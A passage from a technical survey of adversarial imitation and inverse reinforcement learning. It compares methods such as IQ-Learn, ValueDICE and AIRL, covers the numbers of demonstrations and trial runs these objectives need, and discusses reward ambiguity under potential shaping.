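and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square root is at least the total variation distance. In the three-action example, the square root is 0.318 and the distance is 0.3. For true rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation gap per step cannot exceed total variation, so a factor of 1 can replace the leading 4. The three bounds then become 3.2, 20 and 24. The nested square roots remain, though. To lower the bound to 5 with the same policy error, $\epsilon_r$ would have to be about $7\times10^{-8}$.

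The bound is tightest when $k$ equals $R_{\max}$. In practice, their scale also affects how well the policy network trains. When Sikchi and colleagues varied $k$ and $R_{\max}$ together, intermediate values worked better than small or large ones, and $k=10$ worked best.

### One demonstration without actions

The main experiments used a single demonstration that recorded the expert's states but not its actions, as a video would. This makes imitation harder because the learner has to discover which actions produce those states. The table shows scores after 2 million steps of practice, averaged over five runs and scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 100. GAIfO and DACfO are versions of GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic that need no expert actions. OPOLO also reuses old data, and f-IRL learns a reward by matching the states the expert visits.

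| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | 81.1 | 13.5 | 83.8 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| DACfO | 94.7 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 86.5 | 19.3 |
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| Supremum loss, policy leads | 86.5 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 94.5 |
| Supremum loss, reward leads | 92.3 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 78.1 | 91.3 |
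| $L_k$, policy leads | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| $L_k$, reward leads | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

The two rows labelled "supremum loss" come from an ablation that put the old loss back into the new system and kept the batch size, reward clipping and number of updates the same. On Humanoid, the policy-led version with the supremum loss scored 94.5, close to the 96.8 with $L_k$, while GAIfO scored 3.9. The average scores over the five robots were 41 for GAIfO, 86 for the policy-led supremum version and 94 for the policy-led $L_k$ version.

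Most of the improvement over GAIfO therefore comes from other parts of the system. The clearest benefit of $L_k$ is on Ant, where it raised the policy-led score from 82.4 to 98.9. With $L_k$, the learner also needed less practice to reach a given score, which Sikchi and colleagues attribute to regression being easier than maximising a gap.

The $L_k$ runs also used interpolated rankings, so even these differences are not due to the loss alone. In a separate test, $L_k$ without interpolation learned more slowly and less steadily. Sikchi and colleagues credit most of the gains to the loss, control of the reward's range and the update schedule, and only a little to interpolation. Comparing the two losses without interpolation would have tested this directly.

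### Opening a door and turning a pen

Preferences made a larger difference on two manipulation tasks, opening a door with a gripper and reorienting a pen with a simulated hand. Success is rare in both, so a learner that starts with random movements gets little guidance. None of the earlier observation-only methods solved either task, even with more demonstrations, and $L_k$ with interpolated rankings also struggled. Adding a ranking of ten recorded trajectories let it solve both. T-REX, which learned from ranked trajectories without practising in the environment at the same time, failed whether it was given 10, 20 or 50 of them.

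The ten trajectories came from the training history of an agent that had learned the task from its true reward, and they were ranked by that same reward rather than by people. They may therefore have included partial successes that a person collecting data from scratch would not have had.

On the door task, the learner also still performed close to the expert when 60% of the comparisons between short trajectory segments were reversed. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that preferences only shape the reward, while the demonstration fixes the goal. But most of the comparisons were wrong in this test, so correct ordering can hardly be the only reason the extra data help. Sikchi and colleagues list the lack of any method for handling noisy preferences as a limitation.

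### Learning action values instead of rewards

Other researchers removed the separate reward player. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from the entropy-regularised game and noticed that a table of action values $Q$ determines both a policy and a reward. As for the expert in AIRL's model, the best policy with an entropy bonus is $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The reward that produces these action values is

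$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Each choice of $Q$ therefore determines the policy player's best response, so the game reduces to maximising over $Q$ alone. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave for penalties that depend on the reward at the expert's state-action pairs, so the optimisation does not cycle when $Q$ is a table.

The penalty on $r$ matters a great deal here. Without it, the objective is

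$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

Along the expert's path, the discounted terms $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ add up to the value of the starting state. The objective therefore simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[Q-V]$, the average of $\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$ on the expert's data, which is the objective of behavioural cloning. The penalty makes the objective depend on the environment again, because the reward at one state includes the value of the next.

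With continuous actions, nobody can compute the sum in $V$ exactly, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate $\pi_Q$ and updates the two networks in turn. With one demonstration that included actions, it nearly matched the expert on all five robots in Garg and colleagues' tests. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. It also reached expert level on the video game Space Invaders from 20 demonstrations.

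Al-Hafez and colleagues developed LS-IQ after finding problems in this method. IQ-Learn's theory penalises squared rewards only on the expert's data, but its implementation for continuous control also penalises them on the learner's, because training was unstable otherwise. They showed that the combined penalty turns the problem into regression towards two fixed rewards, such as 1 on expert data and −1 on learner data. In the three-action example, the best rewards are then (0.273, −0.2, −0.5), which equal $2D-1$ for GAIL's best discriminator $D$.

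Fixed rewards also bound the action values. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100, so LS-IQ clips its training targets to between −100 and 100. It also uses 100 directly as the target on expert data, a heuristic that changes the original problem but improved performance significantly.

LS-IQ also corrects how IQ-Learn handles the end of an episode, after which IQ-Learn sets the value to zero. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, but the learner solved the task with the correction. On six simulated robots, with 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ did as well as or better than GAIL, IQ-Learn and SQIL, an older method that assigns rewards of 1 to expert data and 0 to learner data.

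When expert actions were missing, LS-IQ trained a model to predict them from consecutive states and lost little performance. One version of IQ-Learn did not converge on any of the robots in that setting. Sikchi and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn failed without expert actions and left it out of their table.

### Removing the learner's samples

The reward player normally needs fresh data from the current policy to measure the gap. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed this requirement with a method called ValueDICE. They start from an exact formula for the reverse KL divergence,

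$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)=\min_x\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x(s,a)],$$

where $x$ acts as a cost. Only the last term needs data from the learner. They then write $x$ as the difference between a value now and the discounted value one step later,

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\nu(s',a')],$$

with $a'$ drawn from the current policy. When one adds these differences along a run, all the values except the first cancel, so the last term becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\nu$ at the start. Expert transitions and a set of starting states are then enough.

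Training is still a game in which the policy maximises what $\nu$ minimises, and in practice the two networks take alternating steps. The logarithm outside the average causes an error when batches are small. If $e^x$ is 1 on half the data and 9 on the other half, the correct value is $\log 5=1.61$, but batches of one give 0 or 2.20, which average 1.10. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson found that the resulting gradient bias had a negligible effect on their benchmarks.

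Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, took the bias more seriously. They also objected that ValueDICE mixes in data from a replay buffer when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the distribution the learner has to match. They added that the cancellation depends on an assumption about the samples that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from agents trained by different algorithms. The results depended heavily on which agent supplied the demonstrations, and some runs failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

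IQ-Learn's later record is also uneven. In Sikchi and colleagues' tests with expert actions, it did poorly on some tasks. They suspected this was because they had given it fewer demonstrations than the original work, but Garg and colleagues' robot results came from a single demonstration. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues judged that ValueDICE and IQ-Learn both had mixed results and that adversarial methods often did as well or better. They also considered adversarial methods easier to adapt, for example to demonstrations without actions. Researchers are still developing the inverse-Q approach. *RIZE*, for example, combines IQ-Learn's link between rewards and action values with an adaptive penalty.

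### Solving for the worst reward directly

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the supremum loss over weighted sums of features, where the worst weights point in the direction of the difference between the expert's and learner's feature totals. Earlier methods of this kind needed features chosen in advance, but this one learns them during training, for example by predicting the next state from the current state and action.

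The method trains a network to predict successor features, the discounted total of each feature that the learner will collect after taking a given action. Multiplying these totals by the current weights gives the action values, so the learner needs no separate value network for each new reward. A cancellation like ValueDICE's lets the method estimate the learner's totals from old data. The only optimisation left moves the learner's totals towards the expert's, although the learned features also change during training.

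Given one demonstration with observations but no actions on each of ten simulated control tasks, the method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors. It beat IQ-Learn, which had the expert's actions, and three adversarial methods that did not. It needed no gradient penalty. Switching to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm hardly affected it but made the adversarial methods considerably worse.

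The guarantee still requires that the learned features can express the expert's true reward. Jain and colleagues assume this and support it only with their experimental results. Every test episode lasted 1,000 steps, so survival bias could not appear. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not solve the exploration problem, and suggest starting the learner's practice from the expert's states, as FILTER does.

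## How many demonstrations and trials the objective needs

A learner can only estimate the return gap. It estimates the expert's average reward from $N$ recorded demonstrations and its own from $K$ trial runs in the environment. More trial runs improve the estimate of its own reward, but the number of demonstrations is usually fixed before training starts, so longer training does not remove the error in the estimate of the expert's reward.

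In the three-action example, suppose ten recorded choices happen to be six As, two Bs and two Cs. A learner that plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) then has a gap of zero on the sample under every reward. The real expert plays (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so for rewards between −1 and 1 the true gap can still be 0.2 per step.

### How a large reward class overfits

Let $\Delta_N$ be the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the expert's true return and its average return in the demonstrations. Suppose the environment is known, the true reward is in the class, and the learner makes the largest gap on the sample as small as possible. Then

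$$J(r^*;\pi_E)-J(r^*;\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\,\Delta_N .$$

One $\Delta_N$ comes from replacing the real expert with the sample. The other bounds the learner's gap on the sample, because the expert's policy would have achieved a gap of at most $\Delta_N$ there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give this argument in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with an extra term if the learner also receives an entropy bonus.

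For a single reward, the error of an average over $N$ demonstrations shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. A larger class gives the reward player more chances to find a reward for which the sample is misleading. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the class has $|\mathcal R|$ members, Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, gives

$$\Delta_N\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, a class of 1,000 rewards needs about 212,000 demonstrations, and a class of a million needs about 350,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with four demonstrations.

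If states are continuous and the reward class is unrestricted, no number of demonstrations is enough. This is because a reward that is 1 at the recorded state-action pairs and 0 everywhere else averages 1 on the sample but 0 for the real expert.

Neural networks fall between these extremes. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, measure a class of discriminators by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its best member can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the data. A class that can fit random labels can also fit accidents of the sample. For $m$ recorded state-action pairs, their bound has the form

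$$J(r^*;\pi_E)-J(r^*;\hat\pi)\le\frac{\lVert r^*\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{training error}\big).$$

The estimation error grows with the Rademacher complexity and shrinks with $m$. The factor $\lVert r^*\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ is the total weight needed to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators in the class plus a constant. A smaller class reduces the estimation error but can make this factor larger.

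Xu and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying the weight of a gradient penalty on GAIL's discriminator. Weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than 0 or 10. The theory also favours networks with fewer layers, but removing layers had no significant effect.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the shape of the reward class. For $k$ features, the reported requirement is of order $k\log k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ for Abbeel and Ng's method and $\log k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ for Syed and Schapire's. With the 15 features of the driving experiment, the first is 15 times the second, ignoring constants.

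### Does cloning need more demonstrations?

The older argument for adversarial imitation is that its error bound grows linearly with the length of the task, while cloning's grows quadratically. Xu and colleagues extended this result to discounted tasks. For a divergence of $\epsilon$ from the expert, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for GAIL and $\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for cloning. In their tests with three demonstrations, cloning fell behind GAIL as $\gamma$ increased, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations.

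However, $\epsilon$ measures a difference in occupancies in GAIL's bound and a difference in action choices in cloning's, and neither bound gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given $\epsilon$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied that number directly in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth.

They count errors per run instead of per step. The argument is simplest if the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate chooses a different action from the expert at least once in a run. Up to the first difference, both policies visit the same states, so $p$ is the same whether the expert or the candidate generates the runs. Their returns can differ only on runs where their actions differ, so if returns lie between 0 and $R$, the loss is at most $pR$.

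A candidate with error probability $p$ agrees with all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$. If there are $|\Pi|$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations has

$$p\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The expression $pR$ does not include the length of the task, $T$. In CLIFF, the clone that made all its errors on the first step had $p=0.1$ and $R=100$, so its loss was $pR=10$. If we know only the average error per step, $p$ can be $T$ times as large as that average, which gives the quadratic bound. A complete demonstration can expose an error at any step, so the data limit $p$ directly.

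In this simple case, the guarantee holds for any method that fits the demonstrations perfectly. Foster and colleagues extend it to stochastic candidate policies by training with the log loss, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ summed over the expert's actions. Their bound on the return gap is $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. This bound grows linearly with the task length $T$ if every step can earn a reward of 1, since then $R=T$, but it does not grow with $T$ if the total return has a fixed limit.

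The result has three conditions:

- The policy class must contain the expert.
- The class must not become more complex as the task gets longer. One network used at every step can satisfy this, but with a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. The earlier proof that quadratic growth is unavoidable concerned separate policies of this kind.
- The expert must be deterministic. A deterministic expert reveals its choice in a state the first time it acts there, while a random one has probabilities to estimate. In the three-action example, the estimated probability of A has a standard error of 0.046 after 100 choices and 0.0046 after 10,000.

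For random experts, the leading term becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2\ln|\Pi|/N}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. Foster and colleagues also constructed small problems where no algorithm can improve on the $1/N$ rate for deterministic experts or the $1/\sqrt N$ rate for random ones, even one that can interact with the environment and query the expert.

In their experiments on a walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss relative to the expert did not rise with the length of the run. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the first condition held by design.

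Interaction can still reduce the number of demonstrations when each step has its own policy. For a deterministic expert in an environment with $|S|$ states, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* cites a lower bound of order $T^2|S|/\epsilon$ demonstrations for cloning and an adversarial method that needs only order $T^{3/2}|S|/\epsilon$, which is ten times fewer at $T=100$ if constants are ignored.

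### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A robot often cannot reproduce everything a person does, so the first condition often fails. Suppose the best available policy still errs at a rate of $\epsilon_0$ per step on the expert's states. Foster and colleagues note that the bound for ordinary cloning then gains a term of order $RT\epsilon_0$ that is unavoidable in general and does not shrink with more demonstrations. A stricter limit on how far the best policy's trajectories differ from the expert's removes the factor $T$.

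Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such a learner has to interact with the environment, because it will inevitably make some mistakes and demonstrations alone do not show which ones greatly reduce its return.

The STILE algorithm achieves linear growth in this setting. It compares the candidate policies in pairs, using test functions that distinguish their occupancy measures, and selects the candidate that best matches the demonstrations on these tests. This resembles the supremum loss with a reward class limited to about $|\Pi|^2$ functions, which is why the overfitting error depends on the number of candidates only through $\ln|\Pi|$. The learner's loss is at most $3/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest L1 distance between any candidate's occupancy measure and the expert's, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. But STILE is impractical for neural networks because it requires every candidate's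 occupancy measure, and even 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs.

For their practical algorithm, GUITAR, and unlimited demonstrations, the loss is at most

$$T\,\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\epsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training rounds. The first term measures improvements at the expert's states that the learner's policies cannot make, and no amount of training reduces it. The other two come from imperfect policy training and from the reward player's regret. For a task of 100 steps and 1,000 rewards, reducing each of these two terms to 1 takes a policy error $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 and about 69,000 rounds.

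Interaction with the expert can also be worthwhile when the learner can recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example, which they admit is somewhat contrived. The expert's first action is random and very hard to predict, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. A clone needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, while a learner that can query the expert, as in DAgger, needs only a few queries to learn the correction.

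Adversarial imitation cannot query the expert, but it can use the environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that the errors of cloning with smooth policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The bound of $2\Delta_N$ still holds in that setting if the true reward is in the class, because it does not require the learner to reproduce the expert's distribution over trajectories.

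### Min-max learning as maximum likelihood

With an entropy bonus, the two approaches turn out to be closely related. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the game

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\max_\pi\big[J(r;\pi)+\beta H(\pi)\big]-J(r;\pi_E)\Big\},$$

for tasks of $T$ steps without discounting, where $\beta$ is the weight of the causal entropy. They compare it with maximum likelihood, which picks the reward whose best policy makes the expert's actions most probable. Given unlimited data, the two objectives are the same up to the factor $\beta$. On a finite sample, they are still the same if the environment is deterministic.

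The proof decomposes the return of a single demonstration. Let $V_t(s)$ be the largest return plus entropy bonus that a policy can collect from state $s$ at step $t$, and let $J^*(r)$ be its average over starting states. As in IQ-Learn, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=r_t(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]-V_t(s).$$

When one adds this up along a demonstration, most of the values cancel, which leaves

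$$-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=J^*(r)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t .$$

The left side is the log loss, and the first two terms on the right are the min-max loss. Each $\delta_t$ measures luck as the value of the next state minus its expected value, and $\delta_0$ does the same for the starting state. These terms average to zero over unlimited data, and they are always zero if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic.

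For instance, with reward (1, 0, 0) and $\beta=1$ in the three-action example, the best policy plays A with probability $e/(e+2)=0.576$, and $J^*$ is $\ln(e+2)=1.551$. If a demonstration shows A, the min-max loss is $1.551-1=0.551$, which equals $-\ln 0.576$.

With the min-max loss, lucky outcomes in a random environment can look like the expert's preferences, so it may need more data. Maximum likelihood depends only on the probabilities of the expert's actions, but its loss is generally not convex in the reward, so it may be hard to minimise. It is an open question whether one algorithm can avoid both problems.

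The equivalence also holds in the other direction. If the reward class consists of $\beta\log\pi$ for every policy in some class, then $V_t$ is zero everywhere and luck disappears, even in a random environment. Cloning with the log loss is therefore an instance of the entropy-regularised game. The statistical comparison depends on whether a simple reward or a simple policy describes the expert better.

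For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, the excess KL risk falls as $1/N$. This risk is the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions, minus the divergence that would remain under the best reward in the class. The theorem holds even if no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, but it requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and every feature's weight must affect behaviour.

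The fast rate comes from the curvature of the loss. Sampling error adds a linear term of order $1/\sqrt N$ to the bowl-shaped loss, which moves its minimum by a similar amount. Near the minimum, the loss rises only with the square of the distance, so the excess loss is of order $1/N$. In deterministic environments where the class contains the expert's reward, a lower bound rules out a faster rate for any estimator of the weights.

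### Simple rewards and noisy returns

Li, Zhou and Zhang, in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also count trial runs. Their method learns a model of the environment, keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the most favourable of these. For total returns between 0 and 1, the leading terms are

$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2},\qquad K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2\,(d_E\ln|\mathcal P|+\ln|\mathcal R|)}{\epsilon^2},$$

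where $\mathcal P$ is the class of environment models and $d_E$ measures how hard it is to explore. Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class, and $\sigma^2$ is the corresponding figure for the learner's policies. Bounds that depend on variance in this way are called second-order. If the expert's returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, then $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ is 100 instead of 10,000.

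The number of demonstrations needed grows with $\ln|\mathcal R|$, rather than with $\ln|\Pi|$ as in cloning. Adversarial imitation therefore has an advantage when the expert's aim is simple but its behaviour is complex, as in chess. If the reward class contains only the true reward, the learner needs no demonstrations.

Cloning needs fewer demonstrations when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, on the order of $1/\epsilon$ compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the adversarial method. For example, a gambler who always bets on red is easy to clone, but a method that matches returns also has to estimate the gambler's average winnings from results that vary with luck.

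The lower bound on the number of demonstrations is of order $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$, which is below the method's requirement by only a factor of $\ln|\mathcal R|$. The lower bound on the number of trial runs contains a factor $e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Ten demonstrations reduce this bound by a factor of about 22,000, so the claim that the method uses trial runs optimally applies only when demonstrations are very scarce.

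A neural-network version scored 5,816 on Humanoid, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for behavioral cloning. On Hopper and Walker, it scored about the same as OPT-AIL, an earlier adversarial method.

### Fast rates for a different gap

Zhou, Li and colleagues obtain faster rates for both demonstrations and trial runs in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. They penalise squared rewards, with weight $\alpha$, and the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, with weight $\tau$. The penalties add curvature to both players' problems. The regularised saddle-point gap, which measures how far the players are from an equilibrium of the penalised game, then falls as $1/K+1/N$, even for random experts.

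The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the length of the task. In the last two columns, $\epsilon$ is the target for the criterion in that row.

| Source | Setting and main assumptions | Criterion | Demonstrations | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Cloning; policy class contains a deterministic expert | True return gap | 1/ε | 0 |
| Foster and colleagues | Cloning; policy class contains a random expert | True return gap | 1/ε² | 0 |
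| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Known environment; linear rewards, including the true one; no entropy bonus | True return gap | 1/ε² | 0 |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Known environment; linear rewards; fixed entropy bonus | Excess KL risk | 1/ε | 0 |
| *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* | Classes contain the true reward and environment | Largest return gap | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
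| *Provable Benefits of Regularization* | Convex reward class; fixed penalties; value functions that the learner can represent | Regularised saddle-point gap | 1/ε | 1/ε |

For $\epsilon=0.01$, $1/\epsilon$ is 100 and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000, but the constants are large. Foster and colleagues' bound for a deterministic expert requires about 14,000 demonstrations with a million candidate policies, returns between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence.

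The convergence rate depends on the criterion, so a $1/N$ rate for KL divergence is consistent with a $1/\sqrt N$ rate for the return gap. In the three-action example, fitting the expert's probabilities to 100 demonstrations typically leaves a KL divergence of about 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the return gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\times0.01}=0.14$ for rewards between −1 and 1. With 10,000 demonstrations, the divergence falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, but the bound on the return gap falls only tenfold, to 0.014.

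As with GAIL's entropy bonus, the regularised gap can be zero while the learner still differs from the expert. With $\alpha=1$, $\tau=0.1$, equal weight on expert and learner data in the reward penalty, and a uniform reference policy, the three-action example has its equilibrium at about (0.670, 0.215, 0.115), where the true return gap can be 0.06 per step. For rewards between −1 and 1, the reward penalty can offset a true gap of up to $\alpha/2$ per step, and the policy penalty can offset up to $\tau$ times the expert's KL divergence from the reference policy. To guarantee a true gap of order $\epsilon$ in this way, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ must both shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$. The sample requirements contain terms in $1/(\alpha\epsilon)$ and $1/(\tau\epsilon)$, so they return to order $1/\epsilon^2$.

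## What the learned reward reveals about the expert's aims

A learner can match the expert perfectly under a reward that has little to do with what the expert wanted. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and more demonstrations from the same environment do not narrow them down. The game also loses information about the expert's aims, because the reward player chooses rewards that separate the expert from the learner, and no reward does so once the learner matches the expert.

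### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some changes to a reward never change which policy is best. Multiplying it by a positive number is one, and adding a constant to every step is another if all runs are equally long. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change in 1999, called potential shaping. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds the discounted rise in potential to the reward for each move:

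$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a run, the potentials cancel as the values do in IQ-Learn. If the potential at the end is zero, only the starting state's term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, remains, and it is the same for every policy. According to the 1999 theorem, as Fu and colleagues restate it, shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics, and no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to do so.

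Suppose each run starts in state S, where going left leads to L and going right leads to R. The run ends when the agent leaves L or R. The only true reward is 1, for leaving L. Let $\gamma=1$, and let R have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 0 |
| L to the end | 1 | 1 |
| S to R | 0 | 5 |
| R to the end | 0 | −5 |

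Going left returns 1 and going right returns 0 under both rewards, so we could not tell the two rewards apart however long we watched the expert in this environment.

Now suppose that going right leads straight to the end. Going left is still better, by 1 to 0. But if the shaped reward was stored by state and action, the learner still gets 5 for going right from S, and it no longer passes through R, where it would have lost the 5 again. It therefore goes right. If the reward was instead stored by state alone, with 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, the learner still goes left.

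The error comes from storing the reward by state and action, which builds the old dynamics into it. If the program recalculated the shaping term from the actual next state, the reward for going right would be $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(S)=0$, and going left would still be best.

Ambiguity in the learned reward doesn't matter for copying the expert in the original environment. Whether the reward is safe for other uses depends on the kind of ambiguity. The table applies to a learner without an entropy bonus.

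| Difference from the true reward | Copying in the same environment | Adding a second reward there | Changing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No effect | Can change the best policy | No effect |
| Shaping, stored by state and action | No effect | No effect | Can change the best policy |
| Constant at every step | No effect if runs have equal length | No effect if runs have equal length | Can change the best policy if run lengths change |

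For example, suppose a designer adds a penalty of 2 for passing through L. Under the true reward, left is now worth −1 and right is better. Right is also better under the shaped reward. But under a learned reward ten times too large, left is worth 8 and is better than right.

Inferring the expert's intentions from the learned reward is harder still, because the inference can be wrong even if nothing changes. Someone who inspected the shaped reward would see that it gives 5 for going right and might conclude that the expert wanted to reach R.

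If the expert always takes the best action, its behaviour does not show how much better that action is. The expert would go left whether the reward for L was 0.1 or 100. The maximum-entropy model removes this ambiguity, because the expert then goes left with probability 0.73 if the reward for L is 1 and 0.52 if it is 0.1. This only works if the weight of the entropy bonus is known, because doubling both the weight and the reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

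### What remains when the learner succeeds

Once the learner in the three-action example plays the expert's mix of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the supremum loss no longer distinguishes between rewards. GAIL's best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every action gets the same reward. Training a new learner from scratch on this reward would not steer it towards A.

The reward can mislead before that point too, because it describes the expert relative to the current learner. If the learner overshoots to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), GAIL's rewards for A, B and C are 0.63, 1.10 and 0.69. Giving A the lowest reward is a sensible correction for a learner that plays A too often, but it wrongly describes the expert, who plays A 70% of the time.

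An entropy bonus preserves some information, because the reward must then offset the incentive to play uniformly. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the reward that keeps the learner at the expert's mix is $\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ plus a constant. The reward for A is then 1.25 higher than for B if $\lambda=1$, but only 0.125 higher if $\lambda=0.1$.

The basic form of AIRL learns exactly this reward, with $\lambda=1$. It rewards the learner for choosing what the expert would have chosen, whatever the consequences. If left and right swapped destinations in the example with L and R, the learner would still go left, which would now lead to R.

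Training also loses information in practice. Fu and colleagues observed that the final reward often explains behaviour only close to the latest policy, because the networks lose the corrections they gave to earlier policies. This makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on that reward. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on learner data from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

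### AIRL's reward and shaping terms

The full version of AIRL splits the function inside its discriminator into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function, $h$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s).$$

The discriminator uses all of $f$ during training. Afterwards, we keep $g$ and discard $h$, hoping that $h$ has captured everything specific to the training environment.

The L and R example shows why this might work. With an entropy weight of 1, the expert goes left with probability 0.731, so the best $f$ is $\log 0.731=-0.313$ for left and $-1.313$ for right. Let $g$ be the true reward, which is 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, and let $h$ be the value of each state, which is 1 at L, 0 at R and $\log(e+1)=1.313$ at S. Adding the reward at S to the value of the next state and subtracting the value of S gives the same $f$: $0+1-1.313=-0.313$ for left and $0+0-1.313=-1.313$ for right.

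Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. They first prove that a learned reward is disentangled from all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward also depends only on the state and reproduces the expert's policy, and the training environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states. If the environment is also deterministic, they prove that AIRL's best $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and its best $h$ equals the value function plus a constant.

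Restricting the reward to states is not enough without decomposability. In the example, S links L to R, but nothing links S to either, so a reward of 0 at S, −1 at L and −2 at R explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true one. If the environment then changes so that going right leads straight to the end, this reward gives 0 for right and −1 for left, and the learner wrongly goes left. Fu and colleagues suggest that, if all states can already reach one another, letting the agent stay put in every state satisfies the decomposability condition.

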